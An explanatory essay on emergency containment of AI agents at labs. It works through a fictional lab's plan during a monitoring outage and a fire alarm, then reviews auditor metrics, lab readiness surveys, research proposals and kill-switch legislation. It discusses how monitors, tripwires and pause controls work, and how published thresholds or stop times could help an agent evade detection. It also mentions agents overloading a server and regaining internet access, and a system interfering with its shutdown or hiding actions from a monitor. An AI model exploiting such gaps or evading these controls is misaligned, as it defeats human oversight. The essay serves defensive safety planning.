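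The two sides disagree less about short-lived facts. A regulator rarely needs to know at 2 pm that a monitor will be down until 3 pm, and no outside researcher does. It is harder to decide how much to publish about lasting defences.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch it when it misbehaves. Publishing details of the safeguards might reveal a specific weakness, while publishing the alignment practices generally does not. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details confidentially to regulators and trusted evaluators.

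This is a good division, but one of the paper's four priority disclosures needs care. Developers would reveal which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, and this is expected to carry little risk. That is true of a general answer, such as "we look for attempts to leave the sandbox and pause the agent", but an answer that gave the threshold and the response time would be close to a guide for avoiding detection. OpenAI's technical report discloses about the right amount. It announces new tripwires (traps that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) and names some behaviours that will trigger an escalation, but doesn't reveal where the traps are.

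Confidentiality also makes it easier to hide failures. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly solves this. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR could tell readers whether the removed material was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely only on the company under investigation.

Reporting deadlines are less of a problem than they might seem. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. By then most short-lived facts will be out of date. The deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a report that early could describe a control that is still broken. The lab should still send it, through a channel its agents can't read, and ask the regulator not to put it into an AI tool, because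 an official who pasted it into a commercial chatbot for a summary might be giving it to the model it describes.

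## An emergency containment plan for an AI lab, worked through

Fernhill is a fictional lab with 90 staff on the fourth floor of a shared building. On a normal night it runs 240 agents on servers in another city. Forty of the agents are high-risk because they can read model weights, change live systems or spend money. The other 200 work in sealed sandboxes without credentials or outbound network access, and a person checks their results before anyone uses them.

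Fernhill's on-call engineer may pause any agent or cut any connection without asking. Only the duty approver, or a deputy at another site, may relax a control. The security lead takes charge when staff suspect an agent of misbehaving and normally approves the restart of high-risk agents.

Each cell in the plan lists, in order, what changes, who or what decides, what temporarily replaces the lost control, and when the arrangement ends.

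| Control | Evacuation | Power loss | Monitoring outage | Suspected misbehaviour | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Exits unlock; alarm panel; guard at street door; panel reset | Fail-safe locks release; automatic; guard at each open door; locks pass a test | No change | Server room admits responders only; security lead; none needed; case closed | No change unless the drill tests doors; organiser; guard; end of drill |
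| Sessions | Workstations lock, unsupervised agents pause; alarm signal; supervisors at other sites; engineers return | Unsupervised agents pause; on-call engineer; supervisors at other sites; power is stable | High-risk agents stop; automatic after two minutes; a person samples low-risk work; monitor passes a test | Every copy of the model pauses; on-call engineer; people or another model; approved restart | Only the drill's agents pause; organiser; none needed; end of drill |
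| Credentials | Paused agents lose theirs; servers; none needed; restart | Emergency access for repairs; duty approver; second person watches; 60 minutes | As for power loss | Agents' keys stop working; on-call engineer; new keys for responders; permanent | Dummy credentials only; organiser; none needed; end of drill |
| Network | No change | One route to backup site; duty approver; high-risk agents pause first; 20 minutes | One route to spare log storage; duty approver; high-risk agents pause first; 20 minutes | Outbound access closes; on-call engineer; people fetch files; approved restart | Exercise runs in isolation; organiser, after a test; simulated network; end of drill |
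| Monitoring | Alerts go to another site; automatic; deputy on call; staff return | Second monitor takes over; automatic; high-risk agents stop if it fails; first monitor passes a test | Live checks stop; nobody; later review of logs; monitor flags a fake violation | People also read transcripts; security lead; none needed; case closed | Stays on unless the drill tests it; duty approver; agents pause; fixed time |
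| Information | Meeting assistants stop; alarm signal; people take notes; restoration check | Details stay in a people-only channel; on-call engineer; short message to others; control repaired | As for power loss | Agents lose access to the incident record; security lead; printed notes; weakness fixed | Three people know the plan; organiser; none needed; debrief |

Overlapping events need an extra rule, because one event can remove the substitute safeguard that the other depends on. For example, a person samples the low-risk agents' work during a monitoring outage, but an evacuation sends that person outside. When events overlap at Fernhill, the stricter rule applies, except that exits always unlock. If a substitute safeguard is lost, the agents it covered pause.

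### A fire alarm during an outage

At 21:10 on a Friday, the disk in Fernhill's log store fills up and the monitor stops receiving records. The second monitor reads from the same store, so it gets no new records either. The monitor is tested every minute with a fake violation. It misses the next one, so the high-risk agents' permissions stop renewing. By 21:12, 39 of the 40 agents have stopped. The last one is moving a database. The duty approver had given it ten extra minutes to run a fixed list of commands, so it is allowed to continue until 21:22.

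The on-call engineer gets the page at 21:13, while on the fourth floor with two researchers. The engineer starts sampling the low-risk agents' work and phones the security lead, who is on a flight until 01:00. At 21:17 the engineer asks the duty approver, who is at home, to open a route from the log store to spare storage. One high-risk agent is still running, so the approver refuses to open the route before 21:22.

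At 21:21 the fire alarm sounds. The exits unlock, the workstations lock and all three people leave. The emergency laptop stays on the desk. The alarm signal pauses the database agent at the end of its current step. It also pauses the low-risk agents, because nobody is sampling their work any more.

The engineer phones the approver from the pavement at 21:24. The approver checks the list of agents and finds that 239 have stopped. One low-risk agent is still running because it pauses only after finishing its current action, and it is endlessly retrying a failed request. Its error messages had filled the log store. At 21:26 the approver shuts down the agent's sandbox.

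The alarm came from a toaster on the second floor, and the fire crew declares the building safe at 21:50. The engineer goes back up with one of the researchers. At 22:00 the approver opens the route for 20 minutes, and at 22:14 the monitor flags a fake violation again.

### Two decisions that planners could dispute

Some planners would have left the 200 low-risk agents running at 21:21, because these agents hold no credentials and people will check their work anyway. Fernhill pauses them until 22:45, which loses 280 agent-hours, and a shared building may have a false alarm every month. Staff who keep losing work like this will ask for exemptions.

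Other planners would pause low-risk agents, because "low-risk" is a judgement about what an agent can do, and a mistake in that judgement matters most when nobody is watching. Pausing them seems better when an evacuation and an outage overlap. One of Fernhill's low-risk agents had disabled the monitor for all the high-risk ones by writing too many error messages. That agent is invented, but OpenAI's agents did overload a server until it failed. If the monitor is working, Fernhill can let low-risk agents keep running during an evacuation under a supervisor at another site.

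The harder decision is when to restart the high-risk agents. They took up to 534 actions while the monitor was down, including those from the database agent's extra time. If the duty approver can stand in for the security lead, the agents can restart once those actions have been read, which at 200 an hour will be at about 1 a.m. Letting the approver stand in also means the lab doesn't depend on one person being reachable.

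A more cautious planner would wait until morning, because the approver who granted the database agent's extension and opened the repair route would otherwise be reviewing the results of those decisions while tired. OpenAI's outage on 4 July also looked like an ordinary reliability problem at first. Waiting would lose about 390 more agent-hours.

Fernhill waits until Saturday to restart, but it doesn't wait for the security lead. The deputy approver, who took no part in the repair, starts reading the actions at 8 a.m. and approves the restart at 10:40. A lab would have a stronger reason to restart on Friday night if outsiders depended on a service its agents ran.

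### The restoration check

Staff finish the first six steps before any agent restarts, and the seventh before the high-risk agents do.

1. The engineer and the researcher try every lock from the outside, look for missing or unfamiliar equipment, and write down which firefighters came up. The guard at the street door then leaves.
2. The approver tries to use the temporary route after 22:20 and can't connect.
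3. The approver tries the emergency credential, and anything the engineer created with it, and the servers reject them all.
4. The monitor flags a fake violation from every group of servers.
5. The engineer searches the channels that agents can read. At 21:15 one of the researchers had written "logging is dead, back by ten" in a general channel, and the engineer deletes it.
6. The engineer compares the list of agents from 21:10 with the present one. It shows 239 paused agents, one that the approver shut down, and no leftover helpers.
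7. The deputy reads the 534 high-risk actions and a sample of the 13,200 that the low-risk agents took before the alarm.

The evening also exposed three weaknesses. Fernhill limits how much each agent can write to the logs before restarting any of them. It then gives the second monitor its own log store and changes the pause control so it can interrupt an action that never ends.

### How an outsider could judge the plan

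An auditor could ask Fernhill for five figures after every drill and real event. The first is the time to pause, which should run from the start of the problem until the last agent stops. At Fernhill that was 16 minutes. This figure is more useful than the average, which would be much shorter, because the slowest agent is usually the one that needs attention.

The second figure is the share of agents that the pause control covers. On Friday 239 of 240 agents paused, or 99.6%. This figure is accurate only if the list of agents is complete. In July OpenAI overlooked a running version of a model it thought it had stopped. The auditor can compare the lab's list with its computing bill, since an agent missing from the list still uses a server.

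The auditor should also count the overrides that stayed open past their time limit. Fernhill granted two, and neither overran. The count should come from the servers that enforce the limits, because staff who forget to close an override may also forget to record it. Granting too many overrides is a separate problem, which a lab with 300 a year has even if none overran.

Leaks found in drills are harder to interpret, because a lab that reports none may have had none or may never have looked. To check, the organiser can plant a harmless false fact, such as a made-up code word, in the responders' channel and later ask several agents for it. If an agent can supply the word, real information could have reached it the same way. A lab that finds three leaks with this test is probably better prepared than one that has never run it.

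The last figure is the time to full restoration, which for Fernhill was 13 and a half hours. A shorter time isn't always better. OpenAI rebuilt its package server within hours in July, but agents soon got back onto the internet, so the auditor should also ask whether the same cause has produced a second incident.

Fernhill should give the auditor exact figures but publish only ranges, because an agent that knew the lab takes 16 minutes to stop everything would know how long it had to act.

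### What labs disclose about their readiness

The public evidence about real labs is much thinner. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit grades nine AI companies on safety, partly from a survey. The survey asked which of five emergency preparations each company had made:

- a full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster
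- a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict a model's capabilities quickly
- 24-hour contacts with the relevant government agencies

Z.ai, the Chinese company whose model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other". Anthropic linked to its published policies. OpenAI described formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but didn't mention a drill. The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the other four companies didn't return the survey.

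Choosing "Other" suggests that a company has never held a drill, because one that had could have ticked a box. It doesn't prove this, since lawyers may have preferred a vague answer. OpenAI also pointed out that it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update in 2025 because the model flattered users. That is evidence that it can replace a public product, but stopping agents inside the company is a different task, and OpenAI found it difficult in July.

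Z.ai's answers also call for caution. The company received a D- overall and an F for existential safety, and it has no published safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had also reported a drill, a written response plan and the two technical abilities in the previous edition (winter 2025), but had published no formal plan. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Z.ai's five ticks are therefore weak evidence that it is better prepared than companies that gave longer and less definite answers.

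Disclosure has improved somewhat. In the winter edition, the institute found no public plan from OpenAI for controlling its own models when it uses them internally. By the summer, OpenAI had described a monitor that covers all its standard internal coding agents. The institute still couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its findings don't cover changes labs made after the Hugging Face attack.

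### Proposals for emergency preparedness

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with missing decision-makers. They used public documents to model a generic lab that runs coding agents, then applied hazard-finding methods used in aviation and the nuclear industry. The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but named nobody with the power to pause or restrict agents and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. Someone had the authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody had matching authority to shrink one.

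Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that labs may have filled these roles without saying so. Their method also depends on the analysts' judgement, and another team might draw the model differently. But a lab can easily check whether the roles are filled, and it is better to find a vacancy before an emergency. The model also included a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent working at six actions a minute could take 180 actions.

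*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do after prevention fails, and divides the incidents that people can still recover from into two types. Accidental incidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, need automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. In adversarial incidents, an AI system works against the responders, and people have to authorise increasingly severe steps, from closer monitoring to cutting off computing power and, in the worst case, electricity.

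But responders often can't tell at first which type of incident they face. At 21:12 on Friday, nobody at Fernhill knew whether the full disk was an accident. An automatic stop is a sensible first response to both types, but a quick automatic reset is safe only for accidents, so a person should approve the restart. Gruetzemacher also advises responders to remove the threat before they relax the emergency measures, because otherwise they only restore the conditions in which the incident began. OpenAI's July restart is an example of that mistake. The most severe steps are for governments facing a catastrophe, and a lab can't use them. Gruetzemacher considers an earlier playbook from the research group Apollo thorough and more specific than most.

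*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on measures taken before an emergency than on the response to one. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers commit in advance to testing for dangerous capabilities and to adding specific protections when a model reaches a threshold.

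These proposals are mostly compatible because they cover different stages. A lab that can't do everything at once should probably fill the missing roles first, since that takes few resources and the other proposals depend on somebody having the authority to act. Testing for dangerous capabilities matters more in the long run, but it wouldn't have helped Fernhill's engineer on the pavement.

### What governments require in December 2026

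Current rules deal mainly with reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, a federal executive order from December 2025 generally can't override such state laws without an act of Congress. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter reporting deadlines for some incidents. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding obligations.

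| Measure | What it requires or proposes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident report within 72 hours | Became law in December 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Report within two days of serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days of a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
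| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down, incident report within 15 days, obedience to federal shutdown orders | Bill in the US House |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary, with six companies |

The events of Friday night at Fernhill probably wouldn't trigger any of these reports, because they injured nobody and damaged nothing outside the lab. A US nuclear plant, by contrast, has to log a security failure even if staff promptly put a substitute measure in place. Such near misses are some of the best evidence about whether a plan works, so labs should record them even when no law requires it.

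The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go beyond reporting by requiring companies to be able to stop an AI system, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Serious incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

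A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the government would check that it had complied. This provision is valuable because a hasty shutdown could destroy the evidence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

The bill might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. It excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test, although it reached a real company. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to outsiders, so it might not cover a model still confined to a lab. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Congress could close both gaps by covering internal models and any test that affects systems outside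 the test environment.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to slow or stop any system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Lieu has also argued that procedures should be set before an emergency, and that the government should restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less will work. The bill would require orders to be proportionate, but it requires the Secretary only to consider making companies prepare graduated responses.

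Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does specify who would trigger it. What it would shut off is a more troubling question, since hospitals or power companies may rely on the same model as the people misusing it. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but customers would still need their own backup.

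The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before a new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

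The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments are voluntary. A federal system for reporting incidents may follow. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that the government's Super Intelligence Force had asked Emil Michael, an administration official, to set up reporting mechanisms.

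The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for internal controls, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. They could begin by asking each company for a complete list of its running agents, then watch staff try to pause them all.
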